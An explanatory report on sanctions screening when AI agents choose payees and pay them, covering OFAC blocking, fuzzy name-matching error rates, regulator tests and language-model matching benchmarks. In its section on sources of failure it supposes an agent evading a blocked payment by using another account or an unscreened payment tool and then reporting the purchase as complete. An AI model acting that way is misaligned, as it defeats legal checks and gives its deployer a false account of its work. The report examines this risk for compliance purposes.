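# Screening an AI Agent's Counterparties and the Lessons of Sanctions Compliance Failures

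## What does it mean to screen a counterparty, and what changes when an AI agent does the paying?

Screening a counterparty means comparing the parties to a transaction with official lists of people, companies, ships and governments that the law forbids dealing with. Banks commonly use software to screen each cross-border payment before the money moves. In the United States, the main lists come from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the Treasury office that runs and enforces US sanctions. Every US person and company must comply with these lists, not only banks. An AI agent is a language model run in a loop with tools. If those tools can buy, pay or sign contracts, software chooses who gets the money on behalf of a deployer, the person or firm that gave the agent its task, funds and permissions.

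### One payment and the parties to it

A machine shop in Ohio might tell an AI agent to buy a replacement spindle bearing for no more than $4,000. The agent searches, compares offers and chooses a distributor abroad. The shop's bank has no account with the distributor's bank, so the payment goes through two correspondent banks, which hold accounts for other banks and pass payments along.

The distributor is one of many parties to check. The Wolfsberg Group's *Sanctions Screening Guidance* (January 2019) lists what the group's thirteen large international banks commonly screen: payer and payee, agents and intermediaries, bank names and routing codes, ships, and the free-text field where a payer states the purpose of a payment. In trade documents, they also screen the manufacturer, the freight forwarder, the insurer and the ports. For the bearing, the parties to check are the distributor and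 its owners, the distributor's bank, both correspondent banks, the carrier, and any broker or second AI agent that handles the order or the money. The owners matter because an entity is blocked if blocked persons own 50 percent or more of it, even if the entity itself is not listed. The banks also check the shop.

The shop chose only one of these parties. PYMNTS's *OFAC Warning Shows CFOs Sanctions Risk Can Hide in the Payment Route* (2026) describes how the Treasury's powers over correspondent accounts can make a payment route unusable because of a bank several steps away, even when the purchase is still legal. An agent that vets only the seller, however carefully, has not checked the banks that carry the payment.

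### Lists, blocking and the difference from AML

OFAC's best-known list is the Specially Designated Nationals and Blocked Persons List (SDN List). A blocked person is an individual or entity that US persons may not deal with and whose property they must freeze. Besides a name, an entry can include aliases, dates of birth, addresses, and passport and company registration numbers. OFAC also keeps other lists with narrower prohibitions and administers sanctions against whole countries and governments, so a payment can break the law even if neither party is on any list.

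Blocking a payment is stricter than rejecting it. A US bank that receives an order to pay a blocked person may neither forward the money nor return it. It must move the funds to a separate interest-bearing account, which it can debit only with OFAC's authorization. OFAC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) compares such a payment to a bouncing ball that whoever receives it must stop. The duty also applies to intermediary banks. If a transfer between two foreign banks passes through a US bank and involves a designated party, the US bank must block it, according to *Office of Foreign Assets Control*, a chapter of the manual for US bank examiners from FFIEC, the council of federal bank regulators. If a transaction is prohibited but no blocked person has an interest in it, such as a transfer to an ordinary resident of Iran, the bank rejects it instead.

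A customer who orders a transfer to a blocked person loses the use of the money, while one who first asks the bank whether the transfer would be legal is told no and keeps it. This difference is minor for a human customer but matters a good deal for an agent, which can go from finding a seller to ordering the payment without anyone asking. The shop would not get its bearing, and its $4,000 would stay in a blocked account until OFAC licensed the release, delisted the seller or ended the sanctions program.

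Banks also run anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring, often alongside sanctions work. But FFIEC's *Bank Secrecy Act/Anti-Money Laundering Examination Manual* describes OFAC's requirements as "separate and distinct" from the Bank Secrecy Act, the main US AML law. Sanctions screening looks for a forbidden party, and one payment is enough to break the rule, however ordinary it looks. AML monitoring looks for suspicious patterns of activity, which depart from what a customer would normally do or seem designed to avoid a report. FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* gives the example of repeated $3,000 cash transactions that total $30,000 over fifteen days. Amounts and dates are much of the evidence in AML monitoring, but the Wolfsberg Group considers them irrelevant to sanctions screening.

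Sanctions screening and anti-money-laundering (AML) monitoring also have different deadlines. A bank has to screen before it commits to a payment, but the FDIC, a federal bank regulator, gives it 30 calendar days from initial detection to file a suspicious activity report. Regulators also accept that no bank can detect and report every illicit transaction, while OFAC can penalize a sanctions violation without proof of knowledge or intent (strict liability). Neither check can replace the other. A single $4,000 order from a blocked distributor has nothing unusual for an AML system to flag, while a burst of small orders to fifty sellers who aren't sanctioned is unusual enough to flag but passes sanctions screening.

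### The screening pipeline

Screening begins with sanctions lists, which change often. OFAC's *Recent Actions* page shows new designations on August 18 and 20, 2026. Many banks get their lists from vendors that merge and reformat them, which can add to the time between OFAC publishing a name and the bank checking payments against it.

The next step is data capture. For an international transfer, the bank extracts the fields that contain the payer, the payee, the banks and the free text. Paper documents have to be typed or scanned, and either step can garble a name. Even the best matching software cannot detect a name that has been removed, and the Wolfsberg Group asks banks to look especially closely at any point where someone could change or remove information before screening.

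The group defines matching as comparing one string of text with another. An exact comparison would miss a name with a swapped letter or a different transliteration from Arabic or Russian, so banks use fuzzy matching, which scores how similar two strings are. A score at or above the threshold the bank has set raises an alert. OFAC's free public tool, *Sanctions List Search*, has a slider for setting the threshold, but OFAC declines to recommend a setting. Banks also suppress some alerts by keeping lists of customers they have already cleared, and they may skip "weak aliases" such as nicknames and common acronyms.

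An alert is only a possible match, so the payment waits while a reviewer investigates. OFAC rewrote its advice on reviewing alerts in September 2026. The reviewer first checks which list the alert comes from, then compares the full entry with everything known about the party. If only the surname matches and the date of birth differs, the match is probably false. If the full name, date of birth and country all match, a different city is not enough to rule out a match. OFAC used to tell firms to call its hotline when several details matched. It now declines to confirm or rule out matches, so the firm decides and records its reasons.

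The reviewer blocks, rejects or releases the payment. Release also covers deals that OFAC has licensed or exempted. The bank reports each blocked or rejected payment to OFAC within 10 business days, and lists any blocked property it holds on June 30 in an annual report due by September 30. A supplier that passes screening today could be on OFAC's list next week, so banks rescreen their customer files as the lists change. Some banks do this daily, while lower-risk banks may do it quarterly. A bank that discovers a name its system missed also has to consider a lookback, a search through payments already sent.

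The pipeline can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an alert on a party that is not the listed one. A miss is a listed party that the screen or the reviewer lets through. Recall is the share of listed parties that the screen catches, and precision is the share of alerts that are true matches. In an invented example, 20 of 100,000 payments go to listed parties, and the screen raises 1,000 alerts, of which 16 are true matches. Recall is then 16/20, or 80 percent, and precision is 16/1,000, or 1.6 percent. The reviewers must clear 984 false positives, and if they tire and also clear one true match, the process as a whole misses five listed parties rather than four.

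Lowering the threshold generally raises recall and lowers precision. A bank can calculate its precision from its daily work, since someone reviews every alert. To estimate recall, it has to run test names for which it already knows the right answer, because nobody reviews the 99,000 payments that raised no alert.

### How an agent pays

Munday, in *Agentic commerce and the battleground for new payments infrastructure*, a post on the Bank of England's staff blog, uses "agentic commerce" for AI systems that find products, negotiate purchases and execute payments for their users. Davidovic and Tourpe (2026), in *How Agentic AI Will Reshape Payments*, a note for the International Monetary Fund, describe a shift from "click-to-pay" to "decide-to-pay". They find that adoption is still early: most systems help people find and compare products, and a human usually approves the purchase. According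 to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Make Cross-Border Payments Faster* (2026), the near-term opportunity for multinational finance teams is to automate manual work without giving AI the authority to move money. The Ohio shop's fully delegated order is therefore ahead of common practice, though the tools for it exist.

An agent can pay by card using a token, which replaces the card number and which the issuer or network can restrict to particular uses. It can also use a virtual card, a card number that a company issues for a narrow purpose, with built-in limits. In PYMNTS's *B2B Payments Already Have the Controls AI Agents Need* (2026), Ryan Taylor of the payments company WEX argues that programmable controls of this kind could solve one of the hardest problems of agentic AI. Limits on amount and merchant type do cap the loss, but they would not stop a $3,900 payment for bearings to a blocked distributor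 if the purchase fell within them.

An agent with access to the company's bank account can order a transfer instead. The banks then screen it, but not completely. For domestic transfers through the Automated Clearing House, the US network for batched payments, FFIEC makes the sending bank responsible for checking the payer and the receiving bank responsible for checking the payee, and each relies on the other. If the agent had found a seller in Texas, the shop's bank might never have compared the seller's name with a sanctions list, but the shop's own duty would have been the same.

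The third route is a wallet of stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value, typically one dollar. Enzer, Fletcher and colleagues (2026), in *So Your AI Agent Sent Stablecoin to an Iranian Wallet*, point out that wallets already let a user set parameters within which an agent holds, spends and trades on its own. Payment protocols such as x402 let a website attach a price to a web request and an agent pay it automatically. The transfer needs no bank and carries no name, only the address of the receiving wallet. OFAC does list some addresses. It added two linked to Iran's central bank to the SDN List after the issuer Tether and US law enforcement froze about $344 million in tokens tied to them. If an address isn't listed, the payer depends on firms that try to work out its owner from transaction records.

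Much of the payment industry's effort in 2026 has gone into a different problem, identifying the agent. *Know your agent* (Gordon, 2026) reports a warning from Zhuoqun Bian, president of Ant Digital Technologies, that financial firms used to "know your customer" rules must now learn to know the agent. Visa and Mastercard have released tools for managing agent risk and are working with Ant International on a shared protocol, according to *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026). *Know-Your-Agent Testing Targets Agentic Payment Fraud* (Daly, 2026) covers pilots by Visa, the payment software firms BILL and Billtrust, and Kinexys, a unit of J.P. Morgan. Such controls can help a seller or a bank establish who is spending, but they don't establish whether the distributor is a blocked person, so even a perfectly identified agent can still pay one.

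### What changes when software picks the payee

Screening is easier when a company deals with the same counterparties repeatedly. A company that buys from the same forty suppliers can collect their registration documents once, clear their false positives once, and rescreen the file when the lists change. PYMNTS's *Why It's Time to Know Your Agent* (2026) describes agents that query suppliers, compare prices and issue purchase orders. Such an agent may deal with most of its sellers only once. For those sellers, it has no earlier clearance to rely on and often no date of birth or registration number to settle an alert, so each alert takes more work to resolve.

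Speed makes this worse. Davidovic and Tourpe expect agents to execute payments at machine speed, and human reviewers will not keep up. Either payments wait while people review the alerts, or the deployer lets software clear the alerts.

When an AI agent does the paying, an employee who would have seen the counterparty's name no longer does. OFAC's *I just received an interdiction "alert." What do I do?* warns that software flags some innocent transactions and that human intervention then "becomes critical". FFIEC likewise counts employees who notice something odd among a bank's ways of finding suspicious activity. Enzer and colleagues, lawyers at Cahill Gordon & Reindel, go further and argue that an autonomous workflow eliminates the traditional opportunities for vetting. That seems too strong for bank transfers, where the bank's reviewers still see the alerts. It is closer to right on the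 deployer's side, where a purchasing clerk might have wondered why a bearing distributor wanted its money sent to a company with another name, and closest for stablecoins. Deployers can recover some of this loss by making the agent check every seller against the lists before every order, at almost no cost.

The least familiar change is that the software now chooses whom to pay. Ordinary payment software pays the accounts in its file, but an agent works out whom to pay from text, some of which the seller wrote. The same prompt can also produce different choices on different runs. Davidovic and Tourpe place the main risk in letting adaptive systems make irreversible payments without proper controls, rather than in probabilistic reasoning itself. A seller may be able to persuade the agent. The agent may also try to work around a refusal, treating it as one more obstacle to buying the bearing.

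### Three sources of failure

Suppose the distributor is a blocked person and the payment goes through anyway. Even without any deception, the check may have failed because the threshold was too high to catch that spelling of a listed name, the list was a day old, or a reviewer cleared the alert by mistake.

An outsider or a user may also have evaded the check. The distributor may have sold through a new company with a name that would pass screening. The shop's purchasing manager, impatient for the part, may have split the order so that each piece fell below the shop's approval threshold.

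Or the agent worked around the check without being asked. After the first transfer failed, it found a second account for the same seller or switched to a payment tool the screen did not cover, and reported the purchase as complete.

The bank's records may look much the same in all three cases, but the cases need very different remedies. Better matching catches more misspelled names but does almost nothing about a front company whose name doesn't resemble any listed name. Data on who owns the company would help there. Neither helps if the agent can pay in a way that skips the check.

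## How often does name matching miss a listed party or stop an innocent one?

Regulators have tested banks' screening systems by entering the names of sanctioned parties. The systems catch most names spelled exactly as listed, but fewer when a few letters are changed. One set of global benchmarks from 2020 put these catch rates at about 97 percent and 91 percent, respectively. False alerts are far more common than misses because so few customers are listed parties that nearly every alert concerns an innocent customer. Both error rates depend on how the software compares names and how similar the bank requires them to be to trigger an alert.

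### How software scores two names

Most programs first clean both names, for example by converting them to lower case and removing accents and punctuation. They then score how similar the names are, often from 0 to 100.

Edit distance, also called Levenshtein distance, is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one string into another. *Accuracy improvement in financial sanction screening* (Kim and Yang, 2024) describes it as the most common technique in sanctions screening. A program can turn the distance into a score by dividing it by the length of the longer string and subtracting the result from 1, so a single different letter lowers the score more for short names than for long ones. Kim and Gim, two spellings of the same Korean surname, are one substitution apart and score 1 − 1/3, or about 67%.

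The score also depends on whether the program removes spaces and punctuation before comparing names. Changing the Arabic name "abd al-rahman" to its Turkish spelling, "abdurrahman", takes two substitutions and two deletions. That makes 4 edits over 13 characters, for a score of 100 × (1 − 4/13), or about 69. If the program first removes the space and the hyphen, changing "abdalrahman" to "abdurrahman" takes 2 edits over 11 characters, for a score of about 82. Both scores are below a threshold of 85, so a bank using that threshold and no other method would pay a listed Abd al-Rahman under the Turkish spelling without an alert.

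Jaro-Winkler similarity gives extra weight to the start of a name. If two strings share *m* letters at roughly the same position, and *t* is half the number of those letters that are out of order, the Jaro score is the average of *m* divided by the first length, *m* divided by the second length, and (*m* − *t*)/*m*. Winkler's addition closes a tenth of the remaining gap to 1 for each identical letter at the start, up to four letters. Yusuf and Yusup share four of five letters, so their Jaro score is (0.8 + 0.8 + 1)/3, or 87 on a 100-point scale, and the four identical opening letters raise it to 92. Yusuf and Jusuf also share four letters but differ in the first, so they stay at 87. Edit distance gives both pairs 80. A Jaro-Winkler screen with a threshold of 90 would match Yusuf to Yusup but not to Jusuf.

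Token methods split each name into words and ignore their order. Li Wei and Wei Li score 33 by edit distance but 100 by tokens, which helps when one database puts the family name first. The names also score 100 when they belong to two different people, one surnamed Li and the other Wei. Company names share many words. For example, the invented names Northern Star Trading LLC and Northern Light Trading LLC have three of their four words in common.

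Phonetic methods turn a name into a code for its sound. Soundex, one of the oldest, keeps the first letter, drops the vowels and gives consonants that sound alike the same digit. Yusuf and Yusup both become Y210, so they match. Jusuf becomes J210, so it doesn't match them. Yakub is a different name, but it also becomes Y210 and is wrongly matched.

Banks can combine these methods, but all of them compare spellings, and many names have no single correct spelling. *More than a Technical Problem*, a post from the open sanctions database OpenSanctions, notes that Arabic leaves many vowels unwritten, so anyone writing an Arabic name in Latin letters has to supply them. Its hypothetical example is one person who appears in records as Mohammed Al-Fulan, Mo Alfolan and Mike Fuller. The first two names score 53 by edit distance. A threshold low enough to link them would flag many strangers and would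 probably still miss Mike Fuller.

Legal forms in company names can also cause missed matches. The US list has an entry for "LIMITED LIABILITY COMPANY PROMLOGISTIKA", in which the translated legal form takes up two-thirds of the characters. If a payment lists the company as "OOO Promlogistika", with the usual Russian abbreviation, the difference in length alone keeps the edit-distance score below 45. A program that strips legal forms before comparing names would find an exact match.

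### What happens when the threshold moves

Kim and Yang built a small screening program and measured both kinds of error on 500 mock customer records. They copied 50 of the records from US, EU, UN and Dutch sanctions lists. The other 450 were innocent parties, including 100 they wrote to resemble the listed ones.

The program based 70 percent of a person's score on the name and 15 percent each on the date and place of birth. The name could match approximately, but the birth details had to match exactly. For an organization, the name counted for 80 percent and the country for 20 percent.

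With a threshold of 87.5, the program missed 6 of the 50 listed parties and flagged 161 of the 450 innocent ones. Five of the six misses were people, and the weights given to each detail may help explain them. A person whose name and birthplace match perfectly, but whose date of birth is missing or a day off, scores 85 and raises no alert. Kim and Yang then used natural language processing, software that analyzes text statistically, to set the weights from the data. With the new weights, the program caught all 50 listed parties but flagged 261 of the 450 innocent ones.

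Before the main test, they tried several thresholds on 350 of the records, including 35 that belonged to listed parties. The counts of flagged parties at a threshold of 90 are calculated from the accuracy rates they report.

| Weights | Threshold | Listed parties missed (of 35) | Innocent parties flagged (of 315) | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set by hand | 80 | 3 | 175 | 91% | 15% |
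| Set by hand | 85 | 5 | 149 | 86% | 17% |
| Set by hand | 90 | 5 | 72 | 86% | 29% |
| Set by NLP | 85 | 0 | 212 | 100% | 14% |
| Set by NLP | 90 | 1 | 149 | 97% | 19% |

The trade-off between false positives and misses varies with the match threshold. With hand-set weights, raising the threshold from 85 to 90 halved the number of innocent parties flagged without missing any more listed ones. A bank has to learn this by testing its own data, not from theory. The sample is small, though, so each listed party accounts for three points of recall, and Kim and Yang also changed the weights for organizations between the first two rows.

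How much the bank knows about a party matters at least as much as the threshold. At a threshold of 80, the program flagged none of the innocent people but all 175 innocent organizations. Kim and Yang attribute this gap to the data, since they had four fields for each person but only a name and a country for each organization. An AI agent checking a new supplier will often have little more than a name and a country.

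A party counted as caught if any of its listed names raised an alert, even if the program missed the others. The 50 parties had 303 matching names and aliases on the lists, and the program found 146 of them with hand-set weights and 215 with the NLP weights. Comparing strings can't find some aliases at all. For example, Sally-Anne Jones, a recruiter for Islamic State, also used the name Umm Hussain Al-Britani, which a screen can catch only if the list includes it.

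Kim and Yang conclude that the extra false positives are worth accepting because a miss is the worse error. This tradeoff is easier to accept in a file where one record in ten belongs to a listed party. In a bank with a million innocent customers, the same rates would mean flagging about 360,000 of them with the hand-set weights and 580,000 with the NLP weights. Kim and Yang acknowledge that their program was only a demonstration, and a real bank would need a far lower false-positive rate.

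Projective Group, a consultancy, reports that in 2016 the Dutch central bank described similarity thresholds between 70 and 85 percent as the industry standard and considered it bad practice to rely on exact matching alone. The uncleaned spellings of Abd al-Rahman score 69, so even the lowest of these thresholds would fail to match them.

### Why nearly every alert is false

Suppose a bank screens 1,000,000 names, of which 10 belong to listed parties. The screen catches 95 percent of listed parties (its recall) and flags 1 percent of innocent names. On average, it catches 9.5 of the 10 listed parties and flags about 10,000 innocent names. Only about 0.1 percent of alerts are true matches (the screen's precision), so reviewers must check more than a thousand alerts for each true match.

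Perfect recall would barely change the share of alerts that are false, because it would add only half a true alert on average and remove none of the 10,000 false ones. If the bank instead cut the false-positive rate to 0.1 percent, reviewers would still face about a hundred false alerts for each true one. For half the alerts to be true, only about one innocent name in 100,000 could raise an alert.

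Even the 1 percent rate is hard to achieve, because the software compares each name with the whole list. If the list has 20,000 entries, a 1 percent rate allows only about one false match in two million comparisons.

Ten listed names per million records may be too high an estimate. For its *Thematic Review on Compliance with Screening Against UAE Local List* (2026), the Central Bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE) collected about 15 million customer records from all the banks it licenses and screened them itself. It found 15 matches with the country's own terrorism list, two of which the authorities had ruled false, leaving less than one true match per million records. Screening about 15.7 million records against the UN list produced three confirmed and two partial matches. The UAE list has only 290 entries and the UN list 1,000, so a longer list such as OFAC's would probably produce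 more matches.

The CBUAE took the results as evidence that the banks' screening works, since the banks had already found and frozen these accounts. But the regulator had compared full names by edit distance, with thresholds of 90 percent for the local list and 95 percent for the UN list. A listed Abd al-Rahman who had opened an account as Abdurrahman would have scored at most 82 percent on that part of the name, so the regulator's search might have missed him too. The review is therefore good evidence only about names spelled almost as they are on the lists.

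British figures also suggest that true matches are rare. *Sanctions systems and controls in our firms* (2026), a report by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), covers firms that told the regulator they screen. Since 2022, 95 percent of them had found no true match among their clients, and 98 percent had found none among the payments they screened. Every alert at those firms was a false positive, unless a reviewer cleared a true match by mistake.

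Over 90 percent of sanctions alerts are often said to be false positives. Kim and Yang repeat this figure, citing Goethals and Decraemere (2020) and Dean (2022), but did not measure it in real banks. We have found no primary measurement behind it. The figure is still plausible, and probably too low for many firms. It is the share of alerts that are false, not the share of customers wrongly flagged. In the example above, 99.9 percent of alerts are false although only 1 percent of innocent names raise one.

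False alerts also lead to misses. The CBUAE's *Sanctions Screening Testing Thematic Review* (2021) warns that a firm flooded with false positives may overlook true matches and build up a backlog. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to whether reviewers are doing their job. A reviewer or software that cleared every alert in the example without checking it would be right 99.9 percent of the time and would let every listed party through.

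Innocent parties whose payments trigger an alert wait until the firm resolves it. According to the FCA, 47 percent of firms resolved payment alerts within one working day on average, but about a fifth took three to five days.

### What regulators found when they planted listed names

Regulators measure misses by giving banks test files with planted sanctioned names. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking regulator, ran such a test in June 2017. According to McGlynn (2018), in *Seminar on Thematic Review of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems*, the HKMA wanted to learn whether a sanctioned name raised an alert when it appeared exactly as listed, and whether it still did after a minor change. It also asked whether the number of false positives was manageable, how each bank compared with its peers, and whether banks tested their own systems enough. The exact names show whether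 a bank's list is complete, and the altered names test its fuzzy matching.

The CBUAE tested systems in much the same way in September 2020. Its review puts the number of institutions at 30, while a later presentation, *Sanctions Screening Testing Outcomes & Lessons Learned* (2021), puts it at 35. The test files held about 3,000 listed names, plus clean names and names that an algorithm had altered. The CBUAE did not publish the UAE institutions' scores, but it published the global benchmarks it compared them with. These were 97.46 percent for exact customer names and 90.59 percent for altered ones, and 96.26 and 91.82 percent respectively for payments. If the scores are detection rates, as the test design suggests, a typical system missed about one exact customer name in 40 and one altered name in 11.

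An earlier test produced much worse results. In 2014, 30 South African institutions averaged 83.08 percent on exact names and 69.92 percent on altered ones, according to AML Analytics (2025), a company that runs these tests for regulators. Systems may have improved since then, but the later benchmarks cover different institutions, so their higher scores don't prove it.

Other regulators have published similar but less precise results. Chan (2017), in *Sanctions Screening*, reports that most of the Hong Kong banks met expectations on exact names, but results on altered names were less consistent and a few banks fell short. The Dutch central bank (DNB) reports in *Sanctions Act examinations* that two-thirds of the 31 banks and payment institutions it tested did satisfactorily, while the rest let too many sanctioned names and transactions through. In answers to the Dutch parliament, DNB described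 running a fictitious file through 79 systems in their normal business environment. The file contained real sanctioned names, clean names, bank codes, and goods with possible military uses. *The banks can strengthen their sanction screening*, from Sweden's financial regulator, reports that no system detected every name, that larger banks generally did better, and that systems were generally better at screening transactions than customers.

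The FCA has tested British firms with its own tool. Baker McKenzie's *UK FCA Annual Report 2022/23 underlines ongoing focus on sanctions compliance* quotes the regulator as saying that it built the test data from the UK sanctions list. By September 2023, the FCA had assessed more than 90 firms. Its report on that work, *Sanctions systems and controls* (2023), gives no detection rates. It describes some systems as so sensitive that they produced too many alerts for reviewers to handle, while others missed names with only minor variations. Some raised no alert for certain names on the UK list.

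In the FCA's 2026 report, 90 percent of the alerts raised in testing with exact names identified the right sanctioned party, compared with 75 percent for slight variations. The drop shows that small spelling changes hurt performance. Neither figure measures recall, the share of listed parties correctly identified, because both leave out names that raised no alert. Suppose a system received 100 listed names, raised one alert each for 80 of them and identified the right party in 72. By the FCA's wording it would score 90 percent, even though it had failed on 28 names.

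The report is more useful on why the systems failed. One cause was titles left in the name field. For example, "hajji yusuf karimov" scores only 68 out of 100 by edit distance against "yusuf karimov". Some systems skipped one-word names and names with digits by default. Some names failed without raising an alert because they were too long for the system. In several cases, the firm had to ask its software vendor why the system had missed a name.

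Such faults also affect real payments, as in two cases that involved no clever disguise. One retail bank's phonetic and spelling rules did not recognize variants of a party's name, so the bank processed payments after that party was sanctioned. A wholesale bank missed ships linked to a sanctioned person because its filter required a prefix or a particular format before a ship's name.

A firm can buy well-known screening software and still get poor results. *Sanctions Screening Regulatory Requirements in 2026* (AML Analytics, 2026) summarizes a test of gambling firms in Gibraltar, where the same technology gave "materially different results" depending on how firms configured it. Some firms missed exact list entries. The UAE's Capital Market Authority tested 46 systems and found performance less consistent on alternative name forms and on names transliterated between Arabic and Latin script.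 AML Analytics sells such testing, so it has a commercial interest in these findings, but they fit what the FCA and the central banks report.

Misses are probably more common in practice than in these tests. The tests use altered versions of listed names, but a blocked party can choose an entirely different name. They also focus on whether the software raises an alert, not on what happens next. The HKMA's *Feedback from Thematic Reviews of AIs' Sanctions Screening Systems* (2018) does not cover the quality of banks' input data or how they investigate matches. Yet the FCA lists badly handled alerts among the most common causes of the breaches that firms report. In one case, analysts under pressure to meet internal targets skipped mandatory checks, and the bank processed salary payments linked to ships with sanctioned owners.

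A good score can also go out of date because lists and software keep changing. In 2018, the HKMA told banks that testing once a year or less would not give enough assurance. Its *Thematic Review of Sanctions Screening Systems* (March 2026) calls for tests at least annually and recommends hiring an outside firm to run them, according to AML Analytics.

### When an innocent person has a listed name

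Many false positives occur because an innocent person has exactly the same name as a listed party, so even a match threshold of 100 would not prevent them.

TransUnion, a large US credit bureau, sold businesses an add-on to its credit reports called OFAC Name Screen. The software compared a consumer's first and last names with those on OFAC's list, without checking dates of birth or anything else. If both names matched, TransUnion marked the consumer's report as a "potential match". In *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez* (2021), a case about who could sue over the product's mistakes, the US Supreme Court noted that thousands of law-abiding Americans share a first and last name with someone on the list.

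Sergio Ramirez was one of them. A car dealer saw the alert on his credit report and refused to sell him a car, according to Midpage's case summary of *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*. Ramirez sued TransUnion on behalf of a class of 8,185 people with such alerts in their files. He argued that the company had failed to follow the reasonable procedures that the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires for keeping files accurate. Both sides agreed that TransUnion had sent third parties misleading reports on only 1,853 class members.

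According to SCOTUSblog's *TransUnion LLC v. Ramirez*, the Court ruled five to four that only people concretely harmed by a violation of the act can seek damages from a private company in federal court. The 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent out met that test on the accuracy claim, but the other 6,332 did not because their alerts had stayed in the company's files. A jury had already found against TransUnion, and the justices decided which class members could recover, without approving of matching on names alone.

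A date of birth would have cleared many of these people, but only if both records included a correct one. The FCA found customer files where the date was missing or a placeholder. A registration number can similarly clear a company. An AI agent that has only a supplier's name may simply drop a flagged supplier and buy from the next one. The dropped supplier has no report to correct and may never learn why it lost the order.

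## Do language models match names better than string comparison?

Language models are usually better than string comparison at deciding whether two similar records describe the same party, mainly because they raise far fewer false alarms. But they are too slow to search a whole sanctions list, and they dismiss some true matches when they clear alerts on their own. The share of true matches they dismiss ranges from about 2 percent among synthetic customers to about 30 percent among real customers.

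Screening combines three jobs, and a model can do well at one and badly at another. Finding candidates means searching the list for entries that might be the customer. Judging a pair means deciding whether two given records describe the same party. Clearing an alert means applying a bank's policy, which lets a reviewer dismiss an alert only on good evidence.

### Judging two names or addresses

In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, Allen and Hatfield (2025) compared eight language models with common string methods. They paired each of 260 organization names and 429 street addresses from OFAC's lists with an identical copy, an unrelated entry, a variant that should match and a variant that should not, which gave every model 2,756 pairs to score. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was not among the eight, wrote the variants in small batches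 so that the researchers could check them. For "Havin Bank Limited", the matching variant was "Havin Bank Ltd" and the non-matching one was "Haven Banking Co."

The eight models were a larger and a smaller one from each of four families: Anthropic's Claude, Meta's Llama, Mistral and Amazon's Nova. Each prompt contained two strings, a few worked examples and an instruction to reply with a single number from 0 to 100. The main results are averages over match thresholds from 80 to 95.

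The models' advantage in finding true matches depended on how well the researchers prepared the string methods. Against four common methods on the raw text, the larger models found 40 percent more true matches and raised 91 percent fewer false positives. The gain in true matches fell to about 17 percent after Allen and Hatfield cleaned the text and expanded 54 common abbreviations, such as "ltd" to "limited". It fell to 11 percent against the best string baseline, a weighted ratio that runs several string methods and keeps the highest score. Much of the gain therefore came from handling abbreviations, which a short lookup table can easily do. Even against the weighted ratio, though, the larger models raised 92 percent fewer false positives and the smaller ones 80 percent fewer.

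The 11 percent gain is relative, so if the weighted ratio caught 80 of 100 listed names, the models would catch about 89, not 91.

The threshold also mattered much less for the models. String methods lost recall quickly as it rose, but the models' scores clustered near 0 and 100, so moving the threshold from 80 to 95 changed little. A bank could set a high threshold without losing many matches, but lowering it would do little to make screening more cautious.

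Some of the "non-matching" variants look like ordinary misspellings, which makes the false-positive result harder to interpret. For example, models had to reject "Mellot Insurance Corp." as a match for the listed "Mellat Insurance Company". A regulator testing a bank with altered names might use a similar string and count the lack of an alert as a miss. Allen and Hatfield don't report how many variants differ this little, so part of the 92 percent may come from models rejecting spellings that a bank would want to see.

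The test left out people's names because OFAC's lists contain many phonetic transliterations of them. It covered only ten countries whose names and addresses the researchers felt able to check: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, New Zealand, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. All ten mainly use the Latin alphabet, but the most common languages of origin on OFAC's lists are Russian, Arabic, Chinese and Farsi. Half of the test pairs were true matches, so a bank can't expect the same precision from its own alerts.

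### A cascade that saves the model for hard cases

The larger models took about three minutes on average to score 400 pairs, or 0.45 seconds per pair. The string methods scored all 400 in about seven milliseconds, more than 10,000 times faster. At those rates, comparing one supplier with a list of 20,000 names, one pair at a time, would take a string method about a third of a second and a larger model two and a half hours.

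Allen and Hatfield therefore propose a cascade, which uses the model only when cheaper methods leave doubt:

1. If the two strings are identical, return 100.
2. Otherwise, calculate the weighted ratio. If it is below 45, return 0. If it is above 98, return 100.
3. Send every remaining pair to a language model and use the model's score.

The cascade cut the larger models' average time for 400 pairs from 180 seconds to 99, with hardly any change in accuracy. Mistral Large, the fastest of them, took 49 seconds with the cascade. But the researchers chose the bounds of 45 and 98 by examining scores and errors in their own test, so a bank would have to find suitable bounds for its own data.

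Half of the test pairs were deliberately chosen to be hard to judge. A bank compares mostly unrelated names, so it would send a smaller share of its pairs to the model, but the number could still be large. If 1 percent of the comparisons with a 20,000-name list fell between the bounds, one supplier would need 200 model calls, which would take 90 seconds if they ran one after another. That is too slow for a card payment but tolerable when an AI agent first considers a supplier. Allen and Hatfield likewise see more scope for using models in account opening and lending than in payments.

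The model also can't correct errors that the earlier steps make. An exact match returns 100 immediately, so a cascade run on names alone would have flagged Sergio Ramirez just as TransUnion did. Two unrelated names for one person, such as Sally-Anne Jones and Umm Hussain Al-Britani, would probably score below 45, so the model would never receive the pair.

### Judging full records

Reviewers usually have more than a name to work with. *OpenSanctions Pairs* (Smith, Sesodia and colleagues, 2026) tested models on fuller records, which can include birth dates, identity numbers, addresses and aliases in several scripts. The dataset has 755,540 pairs of records from 293 sources in 45 jurisdictions, built from judgments OpenSanctions analysts made while merging lists between 2021 and 2025. In one pair, two men on Pakistan's list of proscribed persons are both named Khalid Mehmood and have the same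 country, but they have different identity numbers and different fathers. OpenSanctions' rule-based matcher gave the pair a match score of 0.98 out of 1.

That matcher is a logistic regression, a formula that weighs 18 measures of similarity between names, dates, identifiers and other details. The table compares it with four of the models running on the researchers' original prompt. The last two columns are calculated from the published rates.

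| Matcher | Precision | Recall | True matches missed per 1,000 | Non-matching pairs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based matcher | 84.5% | 99.4% | 6 | 62% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 96.2% | 99.3% | 7 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | 98.8% | 99.1% | 9 | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 98.4% | 98.7% | 13 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99.1% | 92.1% | 80 | 3% |

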